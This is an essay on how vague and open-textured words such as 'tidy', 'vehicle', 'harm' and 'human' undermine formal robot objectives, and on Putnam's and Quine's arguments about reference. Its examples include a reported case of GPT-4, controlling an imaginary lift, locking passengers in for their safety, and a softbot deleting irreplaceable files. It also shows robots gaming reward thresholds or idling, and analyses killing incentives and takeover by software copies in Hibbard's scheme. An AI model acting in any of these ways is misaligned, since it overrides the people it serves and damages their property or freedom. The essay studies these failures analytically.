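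Bozkurt and colleagues decided against maximising expected robustness. A policy could raise that average by satisfying the formula with a wide margin on a few trajectories while violating it on many others. Robustness also depends on the choice of units. Suppose the warehouse robot's squared distance and load are under their limits by 0.12 square metres and 0.05 kilograms. The score is the smaller number, 0.05, so it depends on the weight. If the load is measured in grams, its margin becomes 50, so the score is 0.12 and depends on the distance. The formula is true in both cases, but changing the unit changes the robot's incentive.

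Adalat and Belardinelli build degrees of truth directly into LTLf. Their labelling function gives each symbol a value between 0 and 1. "Not" subtracts a value from 1, "and" takes the minimum, and "eventually" takes the maximum over time, so the robot receives partial credit before it has finished. In their experiments, these graded rewards did at least as well as all-or-nothing rewards, and better in some environments.

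Partial credit makes the exact wording of a formula matter more. When symbols are either true or false, F(A ∧ F B) and (¬A) U (A ∧ F B) are true of the same traces, because if any A has a B at the same time or later, so does the first A. But if A has the value 0.5 and then 0.9, and B has the value 0 and then 1, the first formula scores 0.9 and the second 0.5 under the usual rules for degrees of truth. Two designers who wrote the same objective in these two ways would therefore train their robots on different rewards.

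## When a predicate is precise enough for an objective

A household robot has orders to keep a room tidy. With no list of tidy rooms to serve as the extension of Tidy, the designer can stipulate a threshold on something measurable, define Tidy from other predicates, or write axioms that every acceptable extension has to satisfy. (Training a classifier on pictures of rooms is another option, with its own problems.)

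### Thresholds, definitions and axioms

A numerical threshold moves a predicate's vagueness from the adjective to the noun being counted. "A room is tidy if at most three things lie on its floor" contains an exact number, but a pair of socks could be one thing or two. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* discusses a predicate Crowd(n), which is true when a stadium holds at least n people. Somebody still has to decide whether a pregnant woman counts as one person or two.

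For a definition from other predicates, planning research has a standard example, which Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, mention in a footnote. A block is clear if nothing is on it:

Clear(x) ↔ ∀y ¬On(y, x)

Many planners store Clear and On separately, so the description of moving block A from B to C has to delete On(A, B) and also add Clear(B). If the programmer forgets to add Clear(B), the model has nothing on B but still doesn't list it as clear. Defining Clear in terms of On prevents that mistake but leaves On undefined, and in one valid sense of the word, a speck of dust is on B. Shapiro and Roberts, summarising Waismann's discussion of the word "analytic", write that the word's definition is no more precise than the least precise term in it, and the same is true of Clear. The designer can define On as well, but some predicates have to be left undefined.

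Axioms narrow down the extension without choosing one. Take five rooms with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 things on the floor. There are 32 possible extensions for Tidy. Suppose the designer adds that any room with fewer things on the floor than a tidy room is also tidy:

∀x ∀y (Tidy(x) ∧ Fewer(y, x) → Tidy(y))

Six extensions of Tidy remain. If the empty room must be tidy and the room with four things must not be, four remain, differing only in where they put the boundary between tidy and untidy. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (2023), in *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, give a geographical example. If a desert is a maximal area with low rainfall, then half of an arid plain is not a desert, whatever "low" means. The axiom excludes most areas without specifying a rainfall threshold. This leaves open whether axioms could ever tie Tidy to tidiness rather than to another property with the same structure.

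### One more thing on the floor

The sorites paradox shows why the line is hard to place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), people usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, who asked how many grains make a heap. For a room it runs:

1. A room with nothing on the floor is tidy.
2. If a room with nothing on the floor is tidy, so is a room with one thing on the floor.
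3. If a room with one thing on the floor is tidy, so is a room with two.
4. The premises continue in this way, one thing at a time, up to: if a room with 999 things on the floor is tidy, so is a room with 1,000.

Therefore a room with 1,000 things on the floor is tidy.

The argument applies one rule of inference a thousand times, inferring Q from "P" and "if P then Q". The first premise is plainly true. The others all assume that adding one sock can't make a tidy room untidy. Philosophers call this property of vague words tolerance. The argument also works in reverse. If 1,000 things make a room untidy and removing one never makes the difference, then an empty room is untidy too. A robot that reasoned from tolerance would never have a reason to pick up the next sock. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on how people reason the same way about an unwelcome task, which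 could always just as well wait until tomorrow.

Rejecting tolerance has a price. If a room with nothing on the floor is tidy and one with 1,000 things is not, classical logic implies that there is a last tidy number:

∃n (Tidy(n) ∧ ¬Tidy(n + 1))

Here Tidy(n) means that a room with n things on the floor is tidy. Theories of vagueness differ over whether this sentence is true and how it could be, and each answer suggests a different reward.

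### What each theory pays for a tidy room

Epistemicists accept the sharp line. They hold that one of the conditional premises is false but that nobody can know which. In Timothy Williamson's version, the line depends on how all speakers are disposed to use the word, but nobody knows how those dispositions determine it. A designer therefore has to stipulate a line or estimate it from people's judgements. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) connects this view with preference learning, in which a system treats what people want as a fact to discover from their behaviour.

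Degree theorists hold that a sentence can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Each step of the sorites then loses a little truth, and the losses add up. Supervaluationists keep truth and falsity as the only truth values, but consider many ways of making a vague word precise, called sharpenings or precisifications. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

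Suppose everybody agrees that a room with at most one thing on the floor is tidy and that a room with six or more is not. The admissible sharpenings of "tidy" are then "at most 1" through "at most 5". The degree of truth falls by 0.2 for each thing after the first. Supervaluation gives no truth value to rooms with two to five things, so the designer has to decide whether to reward them. The last two columns of the table show the strict and the lenient choice.

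| Things left on the floor | Cut-off at 3 | Degree of truth | True on every sharpening | True on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now let the room start with eight things on the floor, let the robot collect its reward once, at the end, and charge it a small cost for each thing it picks up. The best policy leaves this many things lying:

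| Cost of each pick-up | Cut-off at 3 | Degree of truth | True on every sharpening | True on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

With the higher penalty per pick-up, two of the four robots do nothing. Under the degree reward, every pick-up from six things down to one still earns more than its penalty, but the robot first has to remove two things for no gain, so the total comes to −0.05. Whenever a robot acts, it stops exactly on a line. The exact border of "tidy" rarely matters in conversation, because few rooms are near it and nobody is aiming for it, but a system penalized for effort will aim for it every time.

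Degrees and sharpenings also give different results for compound orders. Suppose a photographer wants one tidy room and one untidy room for a pair of pictures, and the robot leaves three things on each floor. By the usual rules for degrees, which Adalat and Belardinelli also use in their temporal rewards, "this room is tidy" has the value 0.6, "that room is not tidy" has 0.4, and the conjunction gets the smaller value, 0.4. But no standard of tidiness could count one of these rooms as tidy and the other as untidy, since each has three things on the floor. The photographer's order is therefore false on every sharpening and gets no reward. Philosophers call such links between statements penumbral connections, and Bennett and Gomez Alvarez count them among the attractions of supervaluation. A designer who wants partial credit can set the reward to the share of sharpenings on which the whole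 formula is true. This gives the same numbers as the degree column for a single room, and 0 for the photographer's order.

Supervaluation also has awkward results. "There is a last tidy number" is true because it is true on every sharpening, yet it isn't true of any particular number that it is the last. The objection from higher-order vagueness applies to both supervaluation and degrees. The borderline range ran from two things to five, and both ends of that range are sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the sorites gives no more reason to believe in two sharp boundaries than in one. This is a serious difficulty for a theory of meaning, but it matters less to a designer, who has to give every state a number anyway and can only choose where the jumps go.

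Dobbe and colleagues conclude that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve vagueness about what counts as safe, and that developers have to deliberate with the people the system affects. The tidy room example supports a narrow version of this claim, because the arithmetic determines what each reward leads to but not which column to use.

### Whose standard counts

Dobbe and colleagues describe a view on which a word's meaning depends on a community's agreement, so Persians and Romans could draw the line for "heap" in different places without either being wrong. Formulas in standpoint logic, which Bennett and Gomez Alvarez build on, can express such differences. A model contains a set of objects, a set of precisifications with an ordinary interpretation for each, and a function that assigns some of the precisifications to each standpoint s. The formula □ₛφ is true if φ is true on all the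 precisifications assigned to s, and ◇ₛφ is true if φ is true on at least one of them. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez read □ₛ as "unequivocally" and ◇ₛ as "arguably".

Suppose two parents accept cut-offs of 1 and 2 things on the floor for a tidy room, and their teenage son accepts 4 and 5. A room with four things on the floor is then unequivocally tidy from his standpoint and not even arguably tidy from theirs. The objective □ₚTidy(room), with p for the parents, is satisfied only when at most one thing is left on the floor. The notation puts the choice of standard in the formula, where the son can read it, instead of inside the labelling function, though it doesn't settle which standard the family should use.

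Sometimes the predicate clearly applies, but it is unclear how far the object extends. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez describe a pile of twigs on a forest floor strewn with other twigs. Suppose nine twigs clearly belong to the pile, a tenth lies at its edge, and a robot has orders to remove the pile and leave every other twig alone. The robot has to take ten twigs if the tenth is part of the pile and nine if it isn't. No action satisfies the order on every sharpening, although there is definitely one pile there.

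Ordinary standpoint logic can't describe this situation if its objects are exact sets of twigs and "part of" keeps its plain geometrical meaning. Each set either contains the tenth twig or doesn't, whichever precisification is used. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez therefore propose variable reference logic, in which an individual is a function that gives an exact portion of the world for each precisification. The pile is one individual, with nine twigs on one precisification and ten on another. The number of individuals can also vary. In one of their examples, a little moisture returns to a valley that crosses a large desert, and some people then count one desert while others count two.

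To test whether a predicate is precise enough for an objective, the designer can work out the best policy under each admissible sharpening and check whether one policy is best under all of them. If there is no penalty for picking things up, clearing the whole floor is best under all five sharpenings of "tidy", so "tidy" can stay vague. With a penalty of 0.10 for each thing picked up, the five sharpenings lead to five different stopping points, so someone has to choose a sharpening. But the test covers only the sharpenings and situations that somebody has thought of.

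### Why a longer definition doesn't end open texture

Waismann's examples of open texture include a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying, and a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. He held that more accurate rules can't remove open texture. In a passage Zeifert quotes in *Rethinking Hart*, he argues that this is because we can't completely foresee the circumstances in which a statement would be true or false.

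Many philosophers would deny that "gold" has open texture, because they think words for natural kinds pick out real divisions in nature and scientists will eventually work out how to classify the odd samples. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, though they note that it could hold only in worlds enough like ours. They find open texture intuitively plausible for words such as "car", "chair", "table" and "house". A household robot's objectives are full of such words, and no future science will settle how they apply to odd cases.

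In law, the best-known case is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, says it plainly covers an automobile, and asks about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. General words have a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where someone has to take responsibility for a decision. "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars", he writes. Hart also considers a judge who takes three features of a standard case and makes them a definition:

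Vehicle(x) ↔ UsedOnLand(x) ∧ CanCarryPerson(x) ∧ SelfPropelled(x)

As Hart points out, this includes an electric toy car and excludes bicycles. It also bans electric wheelchairs, which meet all three conditions. The formula returns "true" for a wheelchair without marking the case as doubtful, so a robot guarding the park gate would turn it away. The designer can add "and x is not a mobility aid", but then it is unclear whether an electric scooter counts as one when its rider has a bad knee. Every added clause settles the case that prompted it but introduces another predicate with its own unforeseen cases.

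A rule can also give the wrong result in its core cases. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller took Hart to mean that the ordinary sense of a word fixes the core of a rule. As Schauer recounts in the *New York University Law Review*, Fuller replied with the example of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, and if its engine still runs, it satisfies all three conditions. Yet the memorial endangers nobody and makes no noise. Removing every borderline case from the predicate wouldn't solve this problem, because "vehicle" was a proxy for what the rule was meant to prevent.

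Courts decide individual cases and remain bound by those decisions, rather than trying to write a complete definition. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) explains how this works in a formal model by John Horty. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is motor-powered and dangerously fast, although people ride it for recreation. The decision ranks danger above recreation. A later court must classify a motorised scooter as a vehicle if the same two reasons apply to it. It cannot classify a child's tricycle as one, since no reason for the ban applies. An ambulance raises a consideration that no court has weighed, so the court may decide either way, and its decision binds later courts.

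Heydari and Leowald infer that the open region narrows as precedents accumulate. That seems right for combinations of reasons that courts have already encountered. It is much less certain for new kinds of reason, and Waismann's examples all depend on something new.

They propose training legal AI with a formal verifier as the source of reward. For a filing deadline, the verifier can certify that the answer follows from the formalised rules. For an open-textured question, it certifies only that the argument covers every required step and that the steps connect. A system could therefore earn the reward for a complete argument that the scooter is a vehicle, and also for a complete argument that it isn't. In Catala, the language they extend, a rule can return a value, a conflict when two exceptions apply at once, or an "empty" result when its condition fails and no exception applies. This would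 be useful in objectives generally, because a robot could stop and ask whenever it got a conflict or an empty result. But the rule would still return an ordinary value for the wheelchair, so the robot wouldn't stop to ask about it.

### "Harm" as a list of protected conditions

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave the language model GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift, under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Passengers had mentioned a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and locked them in for their own safety. When it was later told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that further confinement could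 do more harm than good. He, Nadeem and colleagues note that a model can read "harm" as physical injury alone or as including emotional and reputational damage, and may switch between the two unpredictably.

Rewriting ambiguous rules and telling models which method of interpretation to use each made a panel of model judges agree more often on 5,000 scenarios from real conversations. Agreement is useful in a training signal, but the judges can agree on a bad reading of a rule.

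Weld and Etzioni had taken another route three decades earlier, when the agents in question were planning programs. They left "harm" undefined and had people list conditions that the agent must not upset. Their main example is a softbot, a software robot, with orders to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape. The constraint against this is

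dont-disturb(WrittenToTape(f) ∨ File(f))

For every f, in other words, f is on tape or still exists as a file, and the softbot must not make that false. Let W₀ be the description of the world at the start, Wⱼ the description after the agent's j-th action, and Cθ the condition C with particular objects in place of its variables. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every choice of objects θ,

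if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

A weaker constraint, restore(C), allows the agent to disturb a condition as long as it puts things right by the end. With restore(Compressed(f)), the softbot may unpack a file to print it but has to pack it again afterwards. Formally, for a goal G,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ,

where the last part means that the goal itself requires Cθ to be false.

The planner checks each action before adding it to a plan. Removing paper.tex has the effect ¬File(paper.tex), which breaks the constraint exactly when the file is not on tape. If there is a threat of this kind, the planner has four possible repairs:

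- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and can go ahead. This fails here, because paper.tex exists.
- **Confront.** If the action has the harmful effect only under some condition, the planner makes sure that the condition is false. A delete command that erased files only when the recycle bin was off would be safe with the bin on. The plain remove command has no such condition.
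- **Evade.** The planner makes another part of the constraint true, in this case by copying paper.tex to tape first.
- **Refuse.** The planner drops the action and looks for another way to free space.

Dont-disturb constraints always override the user's goal, and the goal always overrides restore constraints. The softbot therefore refuses an order to free space if it can do so only by destroying valuable files, but it carries out an order even if it must leave a file unpacked to do so.

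The method takes little computation. The time for each check grows with the number of effects of the action times the length of the constraint, whereas an agent with a utility function may have to compare every possible plan to find the best. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is also consistent, because the definition counts only violations that the agent adds, so an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. For example, if somebody's private file is already readable by everyone, the agent may leave it that way.

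The method does not rule out harms that are missing from the list. The tape constraint allows the softbot to empty paper.tex, because an empty file is still a file. It also allows the softbot to delete this morning's draft if a copy from last year is enough to make "written to tape" true. "File" and "written to tape" are as open-textured as "vehicle", but the planner treats them as exact.

Weld and Etzioni acknowledge other limitations. They assume that the agent knows the whole initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has fully predictable effects. Resource use is a matter of degree, and a rule to minimise it might again force the agent to examine every plan. They also leave out most of Asimov's clause about inaction, the clause that probably led GPT-4 to lock the lift. They consider extending the constraints to what people do, but expect users to find such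 an agent extremely annoying, because it might tidy up while somebody was still working or neglect useful work to watch for dangers. They don't claim to have found the right way to formalise harm.

### "Human", as judged by humans

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers any attempt to write human values down as rules probably hopeless, because rules are ambiguous and somebody has to judge the ambiguous cases. His proposed AI learns a statistical model of each person and predicts the value between 0 and 1 that the person would give to each possible future. It then maximises

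Σ f(u_d) / |D|

where D is the set of humans, u_d is the value that person d gives to a future, and f is a function that makes raising a low value count for more than raising a high one. Every person in D has a say, and nobody outside it does, so the objective depends on the predicate "human".

Hibbard suggests defining D, the set of humans, recursively. At each time step, D consists of those whom the members at the previous step judge, by consensus, to be human. This would let in beings created by novel means if existing humans thought they deserved to be included. The AI uses the present D when choosing an action, so it gains nothing by planning to create people who are easier to please.

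Whether D includes the dead can determine whether the AI benefits from killing someone. Suppose three people give a future the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and ignore f for simplicity. The average is 0.6. If the AI dropped people from D whenever it predicted their death, killing the dissatisfied person would raise the average to 0.85. Hibbard therefore keeps the dead in D with a value of 0, so the killing would lower the average to about 0.57.

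No similar safeguard protects the living from losing their membership, so their protection depends on what counts as a consensus. If it means unanimity, people can't lose their place as long as they vote for themselves, but a single member can keep out every child born from then on. If three members in five are enough, 60 people out of 100 can vote that only they are human. Then 36 of those 60 can do the same, then 22, then 14, then 9. The function f gives extra weight to the worst-off members of D, but no weight to the 91 people who are no longer in it.

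A designer could add a rule that anyone who has ever counted as human always will. This prevents the purge, but newly admitted members could still take over. If the 100 members admit 150 software copies of a single person, the copies hold 60% of the votes. They control who is admitted next, and their wishes dominate the average.

Who counts as human under the rule can also drift without any plot. Suppose each generation alters its children slightly and always accepts them as human. "If this being is human, so is one that differs by a single small change" is a sorites premise, and the members of D can make it true by voting for it each time. After a thousand steps, the set may contain beings whom the first members would all have rejected. Hibbard accepts such change because he would regard an AI that kept serving outdated values as a catastrophe, and he asks whether we would want the prejudices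 of past centuries to run our world. But under the recursion, a gradual widening of sympathy and a hostile takeover count the same, because each consists of valid decisions by the current members.

Hibbard admits that trusting the collective judgement of all humans is risky. He points out that the Nazis came to power in a democracy, and that slavery persisted in the United States for most of a century after its constitution established a democracy. The rule also needs an initial set D, whose membership no earlier members can vote on. If someone had started it in the United States in 1790 with the people who could then vote, enslaved people could have joined only with the consent of a set that included their owners.

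## Whether formulas can fix what their words refer to

Hibbard's rule leaves the extension of "human" to a vote. A designer who preferred to fix meanings with formulas alone could keep adding axioms about humans, rooms or boxes until the axioms completely described the intended situation. Some philosophers argue that even then the formulas would not determine what their words refer to.

*The Price of Inscrutability* divides the argument into two premises. The first is that only whole sentences constrain what the words in them refer to, so an assignment of objects to names and extensions to predicates is acceptable if it gives every sentence the right truth value. The second is that many different assignments do this. If both are true, nothing settles which assignment is correct. The first premise is controversial, although several leading philosophers of language have endorsed some form of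 it. The second can be proved, and an example with two boxes and two rooms shows how.

### Swapping the red box and the blue box

In the toy world, the robot has carried the red box into the kitchen and the blue box into the study. A second interpretation exchanges the two boxes wherever they occur, in the names and in every extension:

| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Boxes swapped |
|---|---|---|
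| r | red box | blue box |
| b | blue box | red box |
| k | kitchen | kitchen |
| s | study | study |
| Box | {red box, blue box} | {blue box, red box} |
| Room | {kitchen, study} | {kitchen, study} |
| Brought | {(red box, kitchen), (blue box, study)} | {(blue box, kitchen), (red box, study)} |

Brought(r, k) is true under both interpretations. In the swapped interpretation, r stands for the blue box, and the pair (blue box, kitchen) is in the new extension of Brought. Brought(b, k) is false under both.

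The same holds for every other sentence. The swap, σ, sends the red box to the blue box, the blue box to the red box, and each room to itself. Basic sentences keep their truth values because the new interpretation applies σ to both the names and the extensions, so objects belong to an old extension exactly when their images under σ belong to the new one. Equations keep their truth values because σ never maps two different objects to the same one. Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep theirs because they depend only on the truth values of their parts. If an object d makes an ∃ sentence true under the old interpretation, σ(d) makes it true under the new one, and the reverse also holds. A ∀ sentence keeps its truth value too, because σ reaches every object in the domain.

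Any other rearrangement of the objects also preserves the truth value of every sentence. For example, if σ exchanges the red box with the kitchen, then r stands for the kitchen, Box is true of the kitchen and the blue box, and Brought relates the kitchen to the red box. Four objects can be arranged in 24 ways, and each arrangement gives a different interpretation because every object has its own name. If the intended interpretation satisfies the designer's axioms, so do the other 23. Adding a predicate Red and the axiom Red(r) doesn't exclude any of them. The interpretation that swaps the two boxes, for instance, makes r stand for the blue box and Red true of it.

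Four spoons in a drawer would satisfy the formulas as well as boxes and rooms do, if the predicates were given suitable extensions. Lewis pointed out in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, provided that the theory is consistent and the world has enough things in it.

### A theory of the real numbers that leaves most of them out

The permutation argument changes which objects the words refer to, but not how many objects there are. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem concerns the size of the domain. It applies to first-order theories in a language whose symbols are countable, meaning that they can be put in a numbered list. If such a theory is true under some interpretation, it is also true under one whose domain is countable. Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers are not countable, so a first-order theory of the real numbers in such a language also has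 an interpretation that leaves out most of them.

The conditions that Olivieri and colleagues place on a robot's position use real arithmetic. Every first-order sentence about +, × and < that is true of the real numbers is also true of the real algebraic numbers, which are the real solutions of polynomial equations with integer coefficients. These numbers include √2 but not π, and they are countable. So no formula in this language can require the robot's position to range over all the real numbers instead of only the algebraic ones, though this makes no difference to the robot because its sensors report only a few decimal places.

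In *Models and Reality*, the philosopher Putnam (1980) thought the theorem had much wider consequences. He began with set theory, which proves that the real numbers are uncountable but has a countable model (an interpretation under which all its sentences are true). The logician Thoralf Skolem had already explained why this is not a contradiction. The model's "real numbers" can be paired with its whole numbers, but the pairing lies outside the model, so the sentence "there is no such pairing" is true inside the model.

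Putnam then asks whether observation could pick out the intended model when axioms cannot. He supposes that people know the values of countably many physical magnitudes at every point with rational coordinates, far more than they could ever measure. A stronger version of the theorem lets him cut any model down to a countable part that preserves all those values. He argues similarly that an ideal scientific theory that agrees with every observation has models in which "red" and "touches" apply correctly to everything people can observe, but that no observation determines how these words apply to things too small to see.

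Timothy Bays objected that Putnam can prove these models exist only by using stronger mathematics than the theory he is attacking contains, so his opponents can reject that mathematics. In *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, Button accepts that this is a serious problem for Putnam's argument about a disputed axiom of set theory, but he defends the permutation argument and the argument from countable models. These two arguments need only the conditional "if this theory has any model, it has an unintended one", which can be proved in very weak mathematics. Anyone who thinks the theory is true already accepts that it has a model.

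According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam treated the idea that "cat" might really refer to cherries as an absurd consequence of metaphysical realism. Metaphysical realism is the view that truth is a correspondence between words and a world independent of minds, and that even the best-justified theory could be false.

### Rabbits, rabbit parts and the word "same"

Two decades earlier, Quine had reached a related conclusion in *Word and Object* (1960) without a theorem. A linguist learning an unknown language notices that people assent to "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view. The natural translation is "rabbit", but "gavagai" might apply to brief temporal stages of rabbits, or to undetached parts of rabbits, which are in view exactly when rabbits are. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to one of its parts.

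Quine argues that the linguist can't settle whether "gavagai" applies to rabbits or to their parts by pointing first at the ear and then at the foot and asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes would suggest rabbits, and a no would suggest parts, but the linguist must already have translated "same" to ask the question. If the word translated as "is the same as" really means "belongs to the same rabbit as", the answer is yes even if "gavagai" applies to parts. Quine concludes that changing how identity is translated can always compensate for changing how the noun is translated.

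This also works with the boxes. Suppose each box has a left half and a right half, and let Box be true of the four halves. A half has been brought to a room if the whole box has. Consider "exactly one box has been in the kitchen":

∃x (Box(x) ∧ Brought(x, k) ∧ ∀y (Box(y) ∧ Brought(y, k) → y = x))

The red box has been in the kitchen and the blue one has not, so the sentence should be true. If Box is true of halves and = means identity, the sentence is false, because two halves have been in the kitchen. If = instead means "belongs to the same box as" when it connects halves, the sentence is true again, and so is every other sentence that was true of whole boxes.

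Logicians rule out reading = as "belongs to the same box as" by stipulating that = always means identity. Axioms can't replace that stipulation. The usual axioms state that everything equals itself and that any formula true of a thing is also true of whatever equals it. "Belongs to the same box as" satisfies both here, because the language has no predicate that distinguishes one half of a box from the other.

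Uncertainty about what Box applies to therefore comes with uncertainty about what counts as one box, so a designer has to check both together. For example, a robot's goal might be to bring two different boxes to the kitchen. If its vision program reports each half of the red box as a box, the robot can meet the goal by bringing only the red box. If the program also treats halves of one box as the same object, the robot has to fetch a second box, as the designer intended.

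### Does every reply only add more theory?

One reply, based on causal theories of reference, is that r refers to the red box because the red box caused the robot to store a record under that name. In Putnam and Saul Kripke's version of the theory, someone names an object at a kind of ceremony, and later speakers intend to keep using the name for that object. This assumes that the people at the ceremony could already single out the object. In a later version, a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it. Putnam objects that the dominant source of our beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks, in which case "electron" would refer to textbooks.

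His main objection, which applies to any causal theory, is that writing the theory down is "just adding more theory", and the permutation applies to the enlarged theory as it did to the original. Suppose the designer adds a predicate Causes and the axiom that each name refers to whatever caused its record. The swapped interpretation also changes the extension of Causes, so that it contains the pair (blue box, record of r) instead of (red box, record of r). The axiom is still true, and r still refers to the blue box.

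Lewis replies that Putnam mistakes the causal constraint for a description of it. The constraint requires reference to follow the actual causal chains, and an interpretation can make sentences about causes true without meeting that requirement. The red box produced the record, so an interpretation on which r refers to the blue box violates the constraint, whatever extension anyone gives to the word "causes". Lewis grants that his side can't win the debate by the usual rules, because the sceptic can always ask what fixes the meaning of the words in any answer. But he points out that an account can be correct even if its defender loses the argument.

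This seems right, and it undermines the premise that only whole sentences constrain reference, but it doesn't establish which further constraint is correct. Lewis himself prefers a constraint on the referents. In his view, most classes of things are miscellaneous, but a minority follow real similarities in nature, and words refer to members of this minority where possible. He takes the idea from G. H. Merrill but makes naturalness a matter of degree. Fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge are the most natural, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of fundamental physics. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances choosing natural referents against making the theory true.

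In the swapped interpretation, Brought relates the red box to a room when the robot has carried the blue box there, and the blue box to a room when it has carried the red one there. This relation takes longer to define than "has been carried into", so Lewis's rule favours the intended interpretation. The rule helps much less with Quine's example, because undetached rabbit parts, as Lewis admits in a footnote, seem only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all. The rule probably helps little with "tidy" either, because the competing standards of tidiness reflect household habits, and physics gives no reason to prefer any of them.

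Some philosophers of mathematics turn to second-order logic, whose quantifiers can range over sets of objects as well as the objects themselves. Its induction axiom for the whole numbers covers every set of numbers, whereas the first-order version covers only the sets that a formula can define. As a result, all models of the second-order axioms are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure, which excludes unintended models with a different structure. Putnam answers that the formalism also allows interpretations, called Henkin models, in which "every set" covers only some of the sets, and that using the formalism does not exclude them.

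*Structure and Categoricity* (2015) describes a counterattack on this kind of scepticism. The sceptic relies on first-order model theory, which presupposes an understanding of the whole numbers, for instance when it says that a formula has finitely many symbols. She therefore can't use that theory to argue that nobody has a definite conception of the whole numbers. The counterattack may well show that we can have a definite conception of their structure, but it doesn't help with the boxes, because the 24 interpretations already share one structure. Even a first-order formula that says there are exactly four objects and lists every fact about them is true under all 24.

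### Cameras, grippers and definitions

Some work on AI treats the problem as one of grounding, or connecting a system's symbols to the world. *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding* (2025) models a language as a set of symbols, a function that maps each symbol to the symbols used to define it, and a subset G of symbols that are already grounded. A symbol is groundable if following the definitions leads to a member of G. For example, the symbol Clear is groundable if its definition uses On and On belongs to G.

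The paper proves that if G is empty, no symbol is groundable, which follows almost immediately from the definition. The formalism takes membership of G as given and doesn't explain what makes On refer to one thing being on another.

A robot's camera and gripper connect its symbols to boxes, but *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) is sceptical that such connections give symbols their meaning, even in symbolic AI. It repeats a comparison between making these connections and adding a real cat to every dictionary that defines "cat", and it doubts that pointing at a cat gives the word its meaning. Quine's example supports this doubt, because a camera aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at rabbit parts.

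Putnam also considered psychologists' proposal that the brain computes in an internal language. He asked how the predicates of this language could have extensions in the world if the program for using them deals only with what is inside the computer. He expected a description of the devices that carry information in from the environment to be good science, but he did not think it would solve the problem of reference, because the description would be one more piece of theory.

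Lewis's distinction also applies here. A description of a camera can be reinterpreted, but the camera works without anyone interpreting the description. When red light reaches the camera, the labelling function either returns "true" for Brought(r, k) or doesn't. Apart from measurement errors, this process settles the label in each state the robot encounters, but it doesn't settle whether the label is about a box or the halves of a box.

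*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares engineers who study a trained vision system with Quine's linguist, and concludes that asking why the system calls one object a "cat" and another a "dog" seems doomed to failure. Quine's argument supports only the weaker conclusion that no number of pictures shows whether "cat" applies to cats or to undetached parts of cats. His linguist can still test "Gavagai" in many situations and find that people assent to it just when they would assent to "Rabbit", and engineers can likewise test whether a classifier labels pictures as people do. *Concept Alignment* (2024) argues that successful conversation isn't enough for people and AI models to understand each other, and that they need a shared conceptual structure. For the boxes, this would mean agreeing on how to count them as well as on when one is present.

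Putnam's solution was to deny that a language can have a complete use and still lack an interpretation. He writes, "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can." He held that people understand a language by mastering ways of verifying its sentences, and that within this practice it is trivial that "cat" refers to cats. One can accept the role he gives to verification without rejecting metaphysical realism, as he did. A working objective uses its labelling function for this verification.

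### Which reinterpretations change the reward

Suppose the goal is Brought(r, k), and consider two possible outcomes. The "names swapped" column exchanges which boxes the names refer to, and the "both swapped" column also exchanges the boxes in the extension of Brought.

| What the robot has done | Intended | Both swapped | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red box to the kitchen | true | true | false |
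| Blue box to the kitchen | false | false | true |

When both change together, the goal is true in the same states, so the robot gets the same rewards and learns the same policy. The indeterminacy shown by the permutation argument is therefore harmless to an objective with a working labelling function. But a mismatch between components matters. If the camera program uses r for the red box and the gripper program uses r for the blue one, the robot will look for the red box and pick up the blue one.

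The argument matters more in practice when a formula is shared without its labelling function. Suppose engineers at one warehouse send those at another a file with the goal Brought(r, k) and the axioms that r and b are different boxes and that k and s are different rooms. The second group can assign r to the blue box without making any axiom false, and their robot will then deliver the wrong box. The first group could add Red(r), but this helps only if the cameras at both warehouses classify colours the same way.

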